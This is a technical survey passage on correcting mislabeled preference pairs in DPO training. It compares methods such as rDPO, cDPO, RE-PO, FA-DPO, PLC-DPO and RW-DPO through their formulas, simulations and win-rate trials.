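The noise rate is hard to determine because a noisy dataset can always be explained without assuming any labeling errors. If 74% of the labels favor one kind of response, people may prefer it 90% of the time and mislabel 20% of the pairs, or prefer it 74% of the time and mislabel none. Collecting more labels of the same kind would make the 74% estimate more precise but wouldn't favor either explanation.

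Reversing every true preference and replacing ε with 1 − ε leaves q unchanged. The reversed preferences therefore fit the data equally well, so we can't even tell from the data whether most labels are right. Luo and colleagues note the same symmetry in their method, which estimates a reliability for each pair. They start it from an ordinary DPO fit so that it converges to the solution in which the labels are mostly reliable.

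Without further assumptions, the data provide only an upper limit on the noise rate. Under uniform noise at rate ε, at most a share 1 − ε of the labels in any group of similar pairs can favor the same side. A developer can check this by grouping held-out pairs by the size of a reward model's margin, regardless of which response the annotator chose. If the labels match the model's prediction on 95% of its most confident pairs, the noise rate can't be much above 5%. If they match on only 80%, the noise rate could be 20%, but the reward model could also be overconfident.

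Estimating the noise rate requires some pairs on which people's true preference is practically certain, and a way to recognize them. On those pairs, the share of labels that match the true preference levels off at 1 − ε, where ε is the noise rate. But clear-cut pairs help little in measuring the size of the margins, because a margin of 5 and one of 10 produce almost the same labels. Luo and colleagues point out that only close calls determine the overall scale of the margins. A dataset therefore needs both clear and close pairs to separate the noise rate from the strength of people's preferences.

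*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* proposes Hölder-DPO, a robust loss that also allows the noise rate to be estimated without clean labels. The estimate relies on what the paper calls a tail contamination assumption. The model must be able to match the true preferences exactly, and near that solution it must give reversed labels almost no probability. If both conditions hold, reversed pairs add almost nothing to the average of σ(m)^γ, where γ is the method's positive constant, so their share can be estimated from how far that average falls short.

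The second condition is reasonable for clear-cut pairs but fails for close ones. Take γ = 1, a true noise rate of 20% and a model that knows the true preference probability p for each pair. The average of σ(m) is p² + (1 − p)² on correct labels and 2p(1 − p) on reversed ones. If p is 99% for every pair, these averages are 0.98 and 0.02, and treating the 0.02 as zero gives an estimated noise rate of 19.6%. If p is 90%, the estimate is 15.6%. If p is 60%, the averages are 0.52 and 0.48, and the estimate is only 1.5%. This calculation takes the assumption literally and doesn't test the full method, but it suggests that the estimate will be too low on datasets with many close pairs. For the unbiased correction, an estimate that is too low is at least safer than one that is too high.

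The paper reports that Hölder-DPO accurately detected wrong labels in controlled datasets. It also found substantial noise in Anthropic's data. Removing the pairs it identified improved the results of several training methods, but some of those pairs could have been ambiguous or poorly written instead of mislabeled.

Xu and colleagues estimate a separate noise rate for each pair instead of using a single rate, but this has a similar problem. Their proof that the estimated rates converge assumes that the model's preferences are already accurate, even though the rates are estimated in order to learn accurate preferences from noisy data.

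### Measured sensitivity

The clearest measurement of what an unnecessary correction costs comes from simulations by Luo and colleagues. They generated preferences from a linear model with 10 or 50 features and between 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons, and repeated each of 12 settings 100 times. Because they knew the true parameters, they could measure the relative error, which is the distance between the estimated and true parameters divided by the size of the true ones. With no reversed labels, the average errors were:

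| Method | Relative error with no wrong labels |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.162 |
| cDPO | 0.239 |
| Mixture likelihood | 0.311 |
| rDPO | 0.445 |

Correcting for mislabeled pairs when there were none nearly tripled the error with rDPO and nearly doubled it with the mixture likelihood. rDPO's error was slightly higher with perfect labels than when 30% of the labels were wrong, where it was 0.436.

Luo and colleagues gave each method the assumed rate with the lowest loss on a clean validation set. This makes the result more worrying, because most developers have worse information for choosing a rate. It is less worrying that they tried only three to seven values, which the paper doesn't list, and almost certainly left out zero. At an assumed rate of zero, rDPO and the mixture likelihood are identical to DPO, and a clean validation set would normally favor a value near zero. Luo and colleagues attribute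 the extra error to methods that assume a positive rate, so it makes sense to include zero in the search.

The formula for runaway margins helps explain why rDPO did so badly. In the simulation's widest setting, the true margins have a standard deviation of 2.5, so many preferences are nearly certain. Because all pairs share the same parameters, nearly tied pairs partly limit the growth of the other pairs' margins. Even so, balancing the average pushes on the margins shows that, on clean data, any assumed noise rate above about 0.09 would make them grow without limit. Only a small penalty on the size of the parameters kept the estimates finite.

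The simulations also give a rough idea of how sure a developer should be that labels are wrong before correcting for them. When 10% of the labels were wrong, DPO's parameter error was 0.364, rDPO's 0.219 and the mixture likelihood's 0.212. rDPO therefore reduced the error by 0.145 when 10% of the labels were wrong, but increased it by 0.283 when none were. A developer who thinks the noise rate is either 0 or 10% would have to be about two-thirds sure that it is 10% before rDPO had the lower expected error. For the mixture likelihood, the reduction and the increase were almost equal, so a probability of about one half would be enough. These thresholds apply to errors in the parameters, which include the scale of the margins. In the simulations with random label errors, the methods differed very little in the direction of the parameters, which determines how a model ranks responses.

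Few papers seem to have tested this directly on language models by reversing a known share of labels and then training with assumed rates below, at and above that share. Chowdhury and colleagues varied the assumed rate from 0.1 to 0.4, but on a dataset with an unknown noise rate. In their experiment with movie reviews, they reversed 40% of the labels themselves, but the paper and its appendix report rDPO at only one setting. Luo and colleagues gave rDPO and cDPO the exact share of labels that they had reversed.

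Even this last choice may have been a mild underestimate, because UltraFeedback probably contained some wrong labels before Luo and colleagues reversed any. If 10% were already wrong and they reversed a random 20%, the total would be 0.1 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 26%, and assuming 20% would leave part of the noise uncorrected. Chowdhury and colleagues largely avoided this problem in the movie-review experiment. They labeled the pairs with a sentiment model, which they also used as the true reward, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Testing a range of assumed rates on data like theirs could show how quickly performance falls on each side of the true rate.

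## Estimating for each pair the chance that its label is wrong

A single noise rate treats an obvious mistake and a sound label alike. Flipping every pair with a negative margin ignores the margin's size, so a margin of −0.02 counts as much as one of −5.86. Bayes' rule can instead give each pair its own probability of being mislabeled. Four recent methods use this probability, or something like it, to decide how much weight DPO should give each label. All four base their estimates on the model they are training, so the model's mistakes can end up in the corrected labels.

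### From a margin to a probability

The mixture likelihood adds two probabilities, (1 − ε) · σ(m) for an order that chance left alone and ε · σ(−m) for one that it swapped. The chance that the label is wrong is the share of the total that comes from swaps:

P(wrong) = ε · σ(−m) / [(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m)].

The same result is simpler as odds. Since σ(−m) / σ(m) = e^(−m), the odds that the label is wrong are

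[ε / (1 − ε)] · e^(−m).

At ε = 0.2, the odds that a label is wrong are 1 to 4 when the margin m is 0, and each unit that m falls below 0 multiplies them by 2.7. The odds are even at m = −log [(1 − ε) / ε], which is −1.39. A label with a margin of −1 is therefore still more likely to be right than wrong, although Wang and colleagues' rule would flip it.

The assumed noise rate matters most for mild contradictions like this one. At a margin of −1, P(wrong) is 0.23 for an assumed rate of 0.1, 0.40 for 0.2 and 0.54 for 0.3.

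The developer can use P(wrong) as the pair's own smoothing value, so that the target for the recorded order is 1 − P(wrong). At ε = 0.2 this gives:

| Margin | P(wrong) | Target for the recorded order | Model's current probability | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.05 | +0.12 |
| −1.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.27 | +0.33 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
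| 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | +0.04 |

This rule covers both smoothing and flipping. At a margin of 0, it is ordinary label smoothing at ε. As the margin grows in favor of the label, the target approaches 1, as in plain DPO. When the margin is below −1.39, the target falls below one half, which makes it a soft flip.

However, the last column never turns negative. At a margin of −3 the target is 0.17, but the model's probability is already 0.05, so training still pushes weakly toward the recorded order. These pushes equal those of the mixture likelihood at ε = 0.2, and this holds for any noise rate below one half. Freezing the target for a while doesn't change the direction. The best margin for a frozen target is log [(1 − P(wrong)) / P(wrong)], which equals m + 1.39. If nothing else affected the pair, repeated rounds of estimating and training would move its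 margin from −3 to −1.61, then −0.23, then 1.16, and the model would eventually memorize the suspected label. The rule can correct a wrong label only by weakening it enough for similar pairs to outweigh it.

### Learning the noise rate during training

RE-PO, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, fits the noise rate while it trains. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. The hidden part here is whether each label is right. *RE-PO* gives every annotator a reliability, which is 1 minus that annotator's noise rate, and repeats three steps on each batch of pairs:

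1. Compute the chance that each label is correct from its margin and its annotator's reliability.
2. Train the language model with these chances as soft labels.
3. Move each annotator's reliability a tenth of the way toward the average chance on that annotator's labels in the batch.

An annotator with a reliability of 0.90 whose labels average 0.80 in a batch would therefore drop to 0.89. At the start every margin is 0, so the average equals the current reliability and the third step changes nothing. The estimate begins to change only when the model's margins move away from 0.

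Applying RE-PO to DPO amounts to using the mixture likelihood with a noise rate fitted to the data for each annotator. With DPO's loss, training keeps pushing the model toward a pair's given label as long as the annotator's reliability is above one half, so *RE-PO* overstates the effect when it describes training as reversing direction on noisy labels once the model has improved. As with the mixture likelihood in general, it is hard to tell a high noise rate from weak preferences.

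A theorem in the paper avoids this difficulty by assuming that the model already gives the exact true preference probabilities. If these aren't all one half, the repeated updates converge to each annotator's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. In practice, starting at 0.9 gave a clearly better length-controlled win rate than starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, although under the theorem's assumptions all four would lead to the same estimates.

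The paper tested the estimates directly using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and copies of UltraFeedback with different amounts of added noise, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones, both for a single annotator and when a second, increasingly noisy annotator joined a stable one. This shows that the procedure can estimate how common artificial errors are, though natural errors may be harder to recognize.

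Most preference datasets don't record who labeled each pair. For the UltraFeedback-based data in its main experiments, the paper treats all the labels as coming from one annotator, so pairs differ only in their margins. MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators, so RE-PO can estimate the reliability of each one. Its estimates were high for most annotators and lower for a smaller group.

RE-PO also works with losses other than DPO's. It defines the probability of the recorded order as σ(loss on the reversed order − loss on the recorded order). For DPO this difference is m, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. For IPO's squared loss it is (m + 1/2)² − (m − 1/2)² = 2m. RE-PO then trains on the logarithm of σ(2m), which is a logistic loss without the fixed target margin of 1/2 that distinguished IPO from DPO. *RE-PO* acknowledges that the new objective can differ from the original for losses of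 this kind.

### Predicting errors from the pair itself

Two pairs with the same margin can have different chances of being mislabeled, because some kinds of pairs may be harder to label. For example, labeling errors may be more common when responses are long and confusing. Suppose the model contradicts the labels of two pairs, each by a margin of −1. If pairs like the first have a noise rate of 0.05, the first label has a 13% chance of being wrong. If pairs like the second have a noise rate of 0.4, the second label has a 64% chance of being wrong.

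In flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), Xu and colleagues estimate a separate noise rate for each pair, using a logistic regression on length, predictability and the model's implicit rewards. This rate goes into the mixture likelihood. The regression uses each feature's average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them, so swapping the responses doesn't change its inputs. This matters because the recorded order may be wrong, and a regression given the recorded winner could learn preferences instead of errors.

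FA-DPO trains the regression on the same likelihood as the language model, without being given which labels are wrong. When the language model assigns a recorded order a probability below one half, raising that pair's noise rate increases the label's likelihood, so training raises the rate for that pair and for pairs with similar features. Training lowers these rates when the probability is above one half. After a warm-up that fits the regression, FA-DPO alternates between updating the regression and updating the language model.

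Unlike RE-PO with a reliable annotator, FA-DPO can push directly against a label. If the regression gives a pair a noise rate of 0.8, the push at a margin of 0 is −0.3, the same as for a flipped pair with a noise rate of 0.2.

Xu and colleagues prove that their loss has the same minimizer on noisy data as the ordinary loss has on clean data, provided the estimated noise rates are correct. Their proof that the estimated noise rates converge assumes accurate preferences, so the two results together don't guarantee that joint training reaches the right answer.

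The features also limit the regression to identifying mistakes that become more common with long or difficult text. Stray clicks are just as likely on short, easy pairs, so the regression can only account for them by adding the same chance of error to every pair, like a uniform noise rate.

### Mixing forward, reversed and tied losses

Posterior label correction, or PLC-DPO, uses an adjustable formula to set its blend of clean, flipped and tied losses. Cho and colleagues first turn each margin into a standardized margin z by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. They then compute three scores:

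- clean: a · e^(z/0.55)
- flipped: b · e^(−z/0.55)
- tied: c · e^(−|z|/1.15)

Dividing each score by the sum of all three gives weights that add up to 1. The constants a, b and c set the starting balance. The main experiments use 0.55 and 1.15, and lower values would make the weights react more sharply to the margin.

For a pair with z = −1 and equal a, b and c, the weights are 0.02 for clean, 0.91 for flipped and 0.06 for tied. PLC-DPO then mixes the resulting corrected loss with the plain DPO loss, giving the corrected loss a larger share when one state clearly dominates. At full strength, the corrected loss makes up 76% of the mix here and plain DPO 24%. About 70% of the total loss then favors the reversed order, 26% the recorded order and 5% a tie.

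With equal constants, a pair at z = 0 has weights of one third each. No state dominates, so the gate gives the correction no influence, and PLC-DPO trains with plain DPO on the pairs that look most like ties. A larger starting constant for ties would change this.

The weights are held fixed while the model updates. If gradients could flow through them, the model could reduce its loss by moving a pair into whichever state gave the lowest loss, without learning anything about the responses. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights aren't calibrated probabilities of an error. A flip weight of 0.91 means that the formula favors a reversed update, not that 91% of such labels are wrong.

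### Leaving most pairs at full weight

Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO) leaves the loss unchanged on most pairs, whereas the methods above change it at least slightly on nearly all of them. Luo and colleagues give each pair a weight w between 0 and 1 and use the mixture likelihood with 1 − w as that pair's noise rate. A weight of 1 gives the standard DPO loss, and a weight of 0 flips the label.

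If each pair's weight w were fitted to the data alone, the method would flip every pair that the model ranks in the opposite order, however slight the disagreement, because the recorded order is most probable at w = 0 whenever m is negative. RW-DPO prevents this with a penalty on −log w. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises steeply at first as w falls, so a pair keeps its full weight until the disagreement is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty then levels off, so it remains finite even for a complete flip.

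A setting called the cut, c, determines how strong the contradiction must be. RW-DPO divides the margins by a measure of their spread to get z, and on the first update it leaves every pair with z ≥ −c at a weight of 1. For the others, the published formula simplifies to

w = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−|z|)).

For the language model, Luo and colleagues set the cut to 0.85. At z = −2, the numerator is 0.573 and the denominator is 0.865, so the first weight is 0.66. The weight is exactly 1 at z = −0.85, and it never falls below 0.57, however large the contradiction.

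Because the weight is inside the logarithm, a weight of 0.66 can greatly reduce the push toward the recorded order. At a raw margin of −2, the push falls from 0.88 to 0.09, whereas multiplying the DPO loss by 0.66 would reduce it only to 0.58.

Later updates can lower the weight further, because the penalty's slope decreases as the weight falls. A second setting, the saturation weight, is the weight at which the slope reaches zero. With a saturation weight of 0.005, the value used for the language model, the weight of a pair that stays at z = −2 settles at 0.64. No pair's weight can fall below 0.54 at this setting, so RW-DPO never flips a label. With a saturation weight of 0.3, the same pair's weight falls from 0.66 to 0.54, 0.46, 0.37 and 0.22, and the next update sets it to 0.

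Luo and colleagues recommend settings that allow a full flip when the goal is to correct labels and the errors are probably on clear-cut pairs. For ambiguous preferences, they recommend settings that only reduce a pair's weight. At most half of the flagged labels in their language-model trials were wrong, which supports reducing the weight rather than flipping.

### Why the margins need rescaling

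The formula for P(wrong) treats a margin of −3 as strong evidence that the label is wrong, but the size of a DPO margin depends on β. Suppose training has lowered the log-ratio of the recorded winner to the recorded loser by 30. At β = 0.1 the margin is −3, and P(wrong) is 0.83 at a noise rate of 0.2. At β = 0.01, which Cho and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both use, the margin is −0.3 and P(wrong) is 0.25. RE-PO uses raw margins, so a small β keeps its estimates close to the starting reliability. This may have hurt its results in Cho and colleagues' comparison of methods.

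Margins also grow as training continues. Luo and colleagues explain that, with a fixed threshold on raw margins, RW-DPO would flag more and more pairs even without new evidence of errors. The correction makes this worse, because reducing the weight of contradicted labels makes the dataset more consistent, so the next fit produces larger margins.

PLC-DPO subtracts the running average from each margin and divides by the spread, whereas RW-DPO only divides by the spread, so a margin of 0 stays 0. Suppose the margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a pair has a margin of 0, meaning the model scores both responses equally. RW-DPO gives this pair a z of 0 and leaves it unchanged. PLC-DPO gives it a z of −1 and, with the settings from the example above, a push of about −0.22 against its label. The push occurs because the pair's margin is below average, even though the model doesn't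 score the rejected response higher.

RW-DPO measures the spread of the margins by their median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when the margins follow a bell curve. A few extreme margins barely affect this measure, but they could inflate an ordinary standard deviation and make other suspicious pairs harder to detect.

After rescaling, a margin measures how unusual a pair is within its dataset and no longer how likely its label is to be wrong. If standardized margins follow a bell curve centered half a standard deviation above zero, 9% of pairs fall below −0.85 whether or not any labels are wrong. In the language-model trials, Luo and colleagues raised the share of reversed labels from 10% to 30%, but the share that RW-DPO flagged rose only from 13% to 18%. The flagged share is therefore a poor estimate of the noise rate.

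### Why correction starts late

Every margin is 0 when DPO training starts. Dividing the early margins by their tiny spread would make random fluctuations look like strong evidence. PLC-DPO therefore runs plain DPO for the first 7% of training and then gradually increases the correction. Luo and colleagues also use plain DPO for the first 7% of their language model's training (43 of 621 updates). Only their simulations, which take much less compute, start from a complete DPO fit.

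Waiting too long is also risky. Xu and colleagues rely on neural networks tending to learn general patterns before they memorize noisy examples. Once the model has memorized a wrong label with a margin of 2, for example, P(wrong) is only 3% at a noise rate of 0.2. Correction has to begin after the model has learned general patterns but before it has memorized the wrong labels. The best moment probably depends on the dataset and the learning rate.

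RE-PO has no warm-up, but its formula has a similar effect. The first updates are label smoothing at the starting noise rate, and the method treats pairs differently only as their margins diverge.

### Self-confirmation

Self-confirmation occurs when a model misjudges some pairs, the method changes their labels to match, and further training on the changed labels strengthens the misjudgment. The risk varies by method. When the annotator is reliable, RE-PO still trains the model slightly toward each pair's recorded order, so a correct label can slowly undo the misjudgment, though the effect may be too weak to matter. PLC-DPO can increase the model's error, and so can FA-DPO and RW-DPO once a pair's noise rate exceeds one half.

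To test PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels and measured how well the flip weight separated the reversed pairs from the rest. The AUROC was 0.731. This is the probability that a randomly chosen reversed pair gets a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen untouched pair, and guessing would give 0.5. The average flip weight was 0.473 on reversed pairs and 0.197 on untouched pairs. Untouched pairs still received about 62% of the total flip weight because there were four times as many of them, though some of them probably had wrong labels too.

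They then extended the plain DPO stage from 7% to 30% of training. If early mistakes had been compounding, starting the correction later should have produced better flip weights, but the AUROC hardly changed, at 0.734. With the 7% stage, only 1.9% of the total correction occurred in the first fifth of training. These results are good evidence against damage from the earliest updates. They are weaker evidence about errors that the model still has after 30% of training, because a longer plain DPO stage would leave those in place.

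Cho and colleagues also compared the flip weights with an outside reward model on 8,000 held-out pairs from the original UltraFeedback. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and the flip weight predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. This agreement can't come from training on the reward model's scores, because PLC-DPO never used them. But the two could still share a bias, as GPT-4 and Wang and colleagues' ensemble could. Cho and colleagues also use this reward model as the main judge of their trained language models, and that evaluation can't reveal a bias the language models share with it.

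Cho and colleagues got much worse results when they reversed the labels of what they call hard pairs. The AUROC was 0.293 with 5% of labels reversed, 0.493 with 20% and 0.592 with 30%. At 5%, the reversed pairs had an average flip weight of 0.074 and the others 0.275, so PLC-DPO treated the false labels as more reliable. Cho and colleagues point out that the untouched pairs contain natural errors, which could pull the AUROC toward 0.5 but don't easily explain a value well below it. More likely, the model had learned the false labels or relied on the wrong features for these pairs.

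They list errors shared by the model and its reference as a remaining weakness. *RE-PO* similarly warns that a badly misaligned starting model could make wrong labels look trustworthy. Its experiments start from instruction-tuned models that already show good preferences, and the paper reports no such failure. A good starting model protects DPO only indirectly, because every margin starts at 0 however good the model is. It helps only if it learns the right patterns once training begins.

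Mislabeled pairs are hardest to detect when the errors follow a feature the model can learn. Luo and colleagues show that such errors can lead DPO to a wrong preference and keep RW-DPO from correcting it. Suppose people prefer correct answers, but the annotators always choose the longer one, and the longer answer is correct in 70% of pairs. The noise rate is then 30%, but length predicts every recorded label. A model that learns to prefer length agrees with all the labels, so every margin is positive and P(wrong) is low for every pair, including the mislabeled ones.

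If some annotators choose responses by length, labels from annotators who don't could reveal the problem. RE-PO could then assign the two groups different reliabilities, but it estimates reliability from how well an annotator's labels agree with the model. If most of the labels come from people who choose by length, the model will learn their habit and RE-PO will rate the careful annotators as unreliable.

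## Trials on data with deliberately flipped labels

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so researchers usually test these methods by adding errors. They swap the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs, train every method on the same altered data, and compare the resulting models. They most often score a model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to a reference model's, with ties counting as half a win.

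The meaning of a win rate depends on the reference model. A 50% win rate against DPO trained on the original labels means the method has made up for all of the damage from the flipped labels. When the reference is instead DPO trained on the same flipped labels, a method's win rate can rise with the noise rate just because the reference gets worse.

In a 2024 trial, rDPO was almost unaffected when 40% of the labels were flipped. In a 2026 trial, it recovered only part of the performance lost to flipping, while two newer methods, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, did better on data with flipped labels than DPO did on the original data. But the newer methods also beat DPO on the original data, so correcting the flipped labels can't be the only reason they did better.

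### A movie-review test with 40% wrong labels

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. Each prompt was the first 20 tokens of an IMDb review. The model wrote four continuations per prompt, giving six pairs, and a sentiment classifier provided both the labels and the final score. The researchers kept only the clear-cut pairs, swapped each label with probability 0.4, and trained on 10,000 pairs.

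After 1,000 training steps, rDPO had a mean score of 0.99, the same as DPO on the original labels. DPO on the damaged labels scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The individual reviews from DPO on the damaged labels had scores with a standard deviation of 0.32, about what we would see if 88% scored 1 and the rest 0. That model therefore seems to have written a clearly negative review about one time in eight.

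The ranking of the weaker methods depended on when training stopped. At 400 steps, DPO had dropped to 0.72, behind cDPO at 0.82. The standard deviations measure variation between reviews, so they don't show how much the results would vary across training runs.

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained reward models on the data with flipped labels and used them for reinforcement learning with PPO. The language model scored 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with a label-smoothed one and 0.94 with the unbiased correction, compared with 0.99 on the original labels. Smoothing helped with PPO, although it did slightly worse than no treatment in DPO.

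Their other experiment used HH-RLHF and assumed a noise rate of 0.1, based on their tuning. They treated the true rate as unknown, so they probably trained on the original labels without adding errors. They measured how much training improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. With Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, the improvement was 45.8% for DPO, 39.2% for cDPO and 51.2% for rDPO. With GPT-2 Large, it was 22.2%, 18.3% and 24.3%. Natural labels make this test more realistic, but it can't show whether rDPO did better because it corrected for labeling errors.

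### Win rates on general instructions

Luo and colleagues ran a harder test in October 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, which covers many kinds of requests. They swapped up to 30% of the labels and used three random seeds per setting. rDPO and cDPO received the true share of swapped labels, which a developer wouldn't know. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, then compared the answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on the original labels. These are the win rates after two passes through the data:

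| Method | No swaps | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped | Mean of 10–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

rDPO recovered about 85% of DPO's loss when 10% of the labels were wrong, but only 35% when 30% were wrong. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO lost nothing at any noise rate. The difference between the two is far too small to matter, since the choice of 2,000 prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.1 points.

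cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every noise rate, and by about as much as the theory predicts. Smoothing at 0.1 on data with 10% wrong labels should act like ordinary DPO with 18% wrong labels. cDPO scored 43.9 in that setting, and DPO scored 41.7 with 20% wrong labels.

Luo and colleagues used Cho and colleagues' recipe for PLC-DPO, including the learning rate, the value of β and the judge. This makes the two papers easy to compare, but their evidence isn't fully independent. Luo and colleagues also chose RW-DPO's main setting on one of the runs with 20% swapped labels, which gives it a slight advantage.

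### When the true preferences are known

In simulations, researchers can measure directly how far a method ends up from the true preferences. Luo and colleagues used the linear model described earlier and tuned every method on clean validation data. They compared three kinds of errors:

- **Random errors** affect every pair equally.
- **Feature-dependent errors** are more common when a feature unrelated to the true preference is large. If the feature is one standard deviation above average, an error is about seven times as likely as at the average.
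- **Clear-cut errors** affect only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 in size, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button on an easy comparison.

The relative error in the second column includes mistakes in the scale of the margins, whereas the angles reflect only how a model ranks responses. The columns for random and feature-dependent errors average over noise rates from 10% to 40%, and the last column averages over 5% and 10%:

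| Method | Relative error, random | Angle, random | Angle, feature-dependent | Angle, clear-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on correct labels | 0.162 | 8.6° | 8.8° | 4.5° |
| DPO | 0.632 | 21.9° | 33.9° | 8.6° |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 21.9° | 33.9° | 8.4° |
| Mixture likelihood | 0.385 | 21.4° | 32.7° | 5.3° |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 21.6° | 33.1° | 6.4° |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 21.7° | 32.4° | 5.3° |

When the label errors are random, every other method in the table estimates the size of the margins much more accurately than DPO, but none ranks responses noticeably better. A model with an angle of 22° gets the order of about 12% of new pairs wrong. cDPO, which isn't in the table, had an average relative error of 0.674, worse than DPO's.

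The mixture likelihood and RW-DPO improve the ranking most when the errors are clear-cut. They give little or reduced weight to a label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction, whereas rDPO gives it extra weight and so improves on DPO's angle by only 0.2°.

The feature-dependent column uses skewed features, which let the errors pull DPO in a wrong direction. At a 10% noise rate, RW-DPO removed a little over a quarter of the extra angle the errors had caused. At 40%, all the methods were off by at least 58°. Knowing the share of wrong labels doesn't help much here, because a loss with a single noise rate doesn't account for the fact that some pairs are more likely to be mislabeled than others.

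### A wider comparison and its margin of error

Cho and colleagues tested more methods in August 2026. For their main test with swapped labels, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for one pass through UltraFeedback. The same Skywork judge compared its answers with those of DPO trained on the original labels, on the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark:

| Method | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped |
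|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

With 80 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80), or about 5.6 points. PLC-DPO leads ROPO by 5 to 11 points, which could be due to chance at any one noise rate. Its lead over rDPO and RE-PO is too large to be due to chance.

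The choice of random seed adds more uncertainty. In a separate test without swapped labels, Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three seeds and used one of those runs as the reference. The three runs averaged a 41.3% win rate on Vicuna. Since the reference run scores 50% against itself, the other two must have averaged about 37%. Two DPO models trained on the same labels can differ by 13 points on this benchmark, which is more than PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO.

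Vicuna was also the benchmark where PLC-DPO did best with this model. Even without swapped labels, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 66.9% on Vicuna but only 52.5% on UltraFeedback's 2,000 test prompts. The win rate also depended on the judge. For the larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PLC-DPO's win rate on Vicuna was 76.9% with Skywork as the judge and 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging the same answers.

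Cho and colleagues' broadest comparison covers 57 combinations of a training dataset, a language model and a benchmark. They swapped no labels for it, and the reference is DPO trained on the same dataset. The datasets include HH-Golden, which replaces the preferred responses in HH-RLHF with better ones, and two relatively clean collections, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k:

| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar-60k | ORPO-mix-40k | All 57 |
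|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 |

The 57 results come from only ten combinations of dataset and language model, because Cho and colleagues tested each trained model on up to seven benchmarks. A single unusual dataset can therefore move the average a lot. Without HH-Golden, rDPO's average falls from 55.5% to 47.1% and PLC-DPO's from 60.5% to 55.6%.

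Two of these datasets provide better evidence that the newer methods can handle wrong labels. When trained on the original labels of Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, PLC-DPO performed about as well as DPO. With 30% of the labels swapped, its win rate against DPO trained on the same labels rose to 72.3% on Nectar-60k and 69.5% on ORPO-mix-40k. Some of the rise is due to DPO getting worse, but PLC-DPO must have declined less. ROPO's win rates on the swapped labels were nearly as high, at 69.3% and 68.7%.

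ROPO's results vary widely from one dataset to another. Liang and colleagues, who developed it, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback and two other datasets. They report that swapping 40% of the labels lowered ROPO's win rate by at most 4%. But ROPO generates new responses to replace information lost with the pairs it discards, so its robustness may come partly from new data rather than better handling of wrong labels.

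In Cho and colleagues' tests, ROPO won only 25.9% of the time against DPO on the original Nectar-60k labels. The developer sets in advance what share of the pairs ROPO discards, so on clean data it discards good ones. That loss alone seems unlikely to explain such a low win rate, and the settings may also have been a poor fit for this dataset.

RE-PO also did worse than in its developers' experiments. *RE-PO* reports that using it generally improved four training methods, including DPO. The small β in Cho and colleagues' recipe, discussed earlier, may explain the difference.

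### Why rDPO's results differ so much

The movie-review test suited rDPO unusually well. The correct label always favored the more positive review, so the wrong labels could cancel out across the dataset. The formula from the theoretical bound implies that 10,000 pairs with 40% wrong labels are about as informative as 400 correct ones, which should be plenty for learning a single trait. UltraFeedback has many kinds of requests and fewer similar pairs for each, so a model trained on it is more likely to memorize individual errors.

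The scoring also hid rDPO's main weakness, which is that its unbiased correction makes the margins grow without limit when the true preferences are certain. They were certain here because, before the swaps, the review with the higher sentiment score always won. Unlimited growth doesn't lower a score that measures only sentiment, because an awkward or repetitive review can still be very positive. A judge of general answers is more likely to notice when a model has drifted too far from its reference model.

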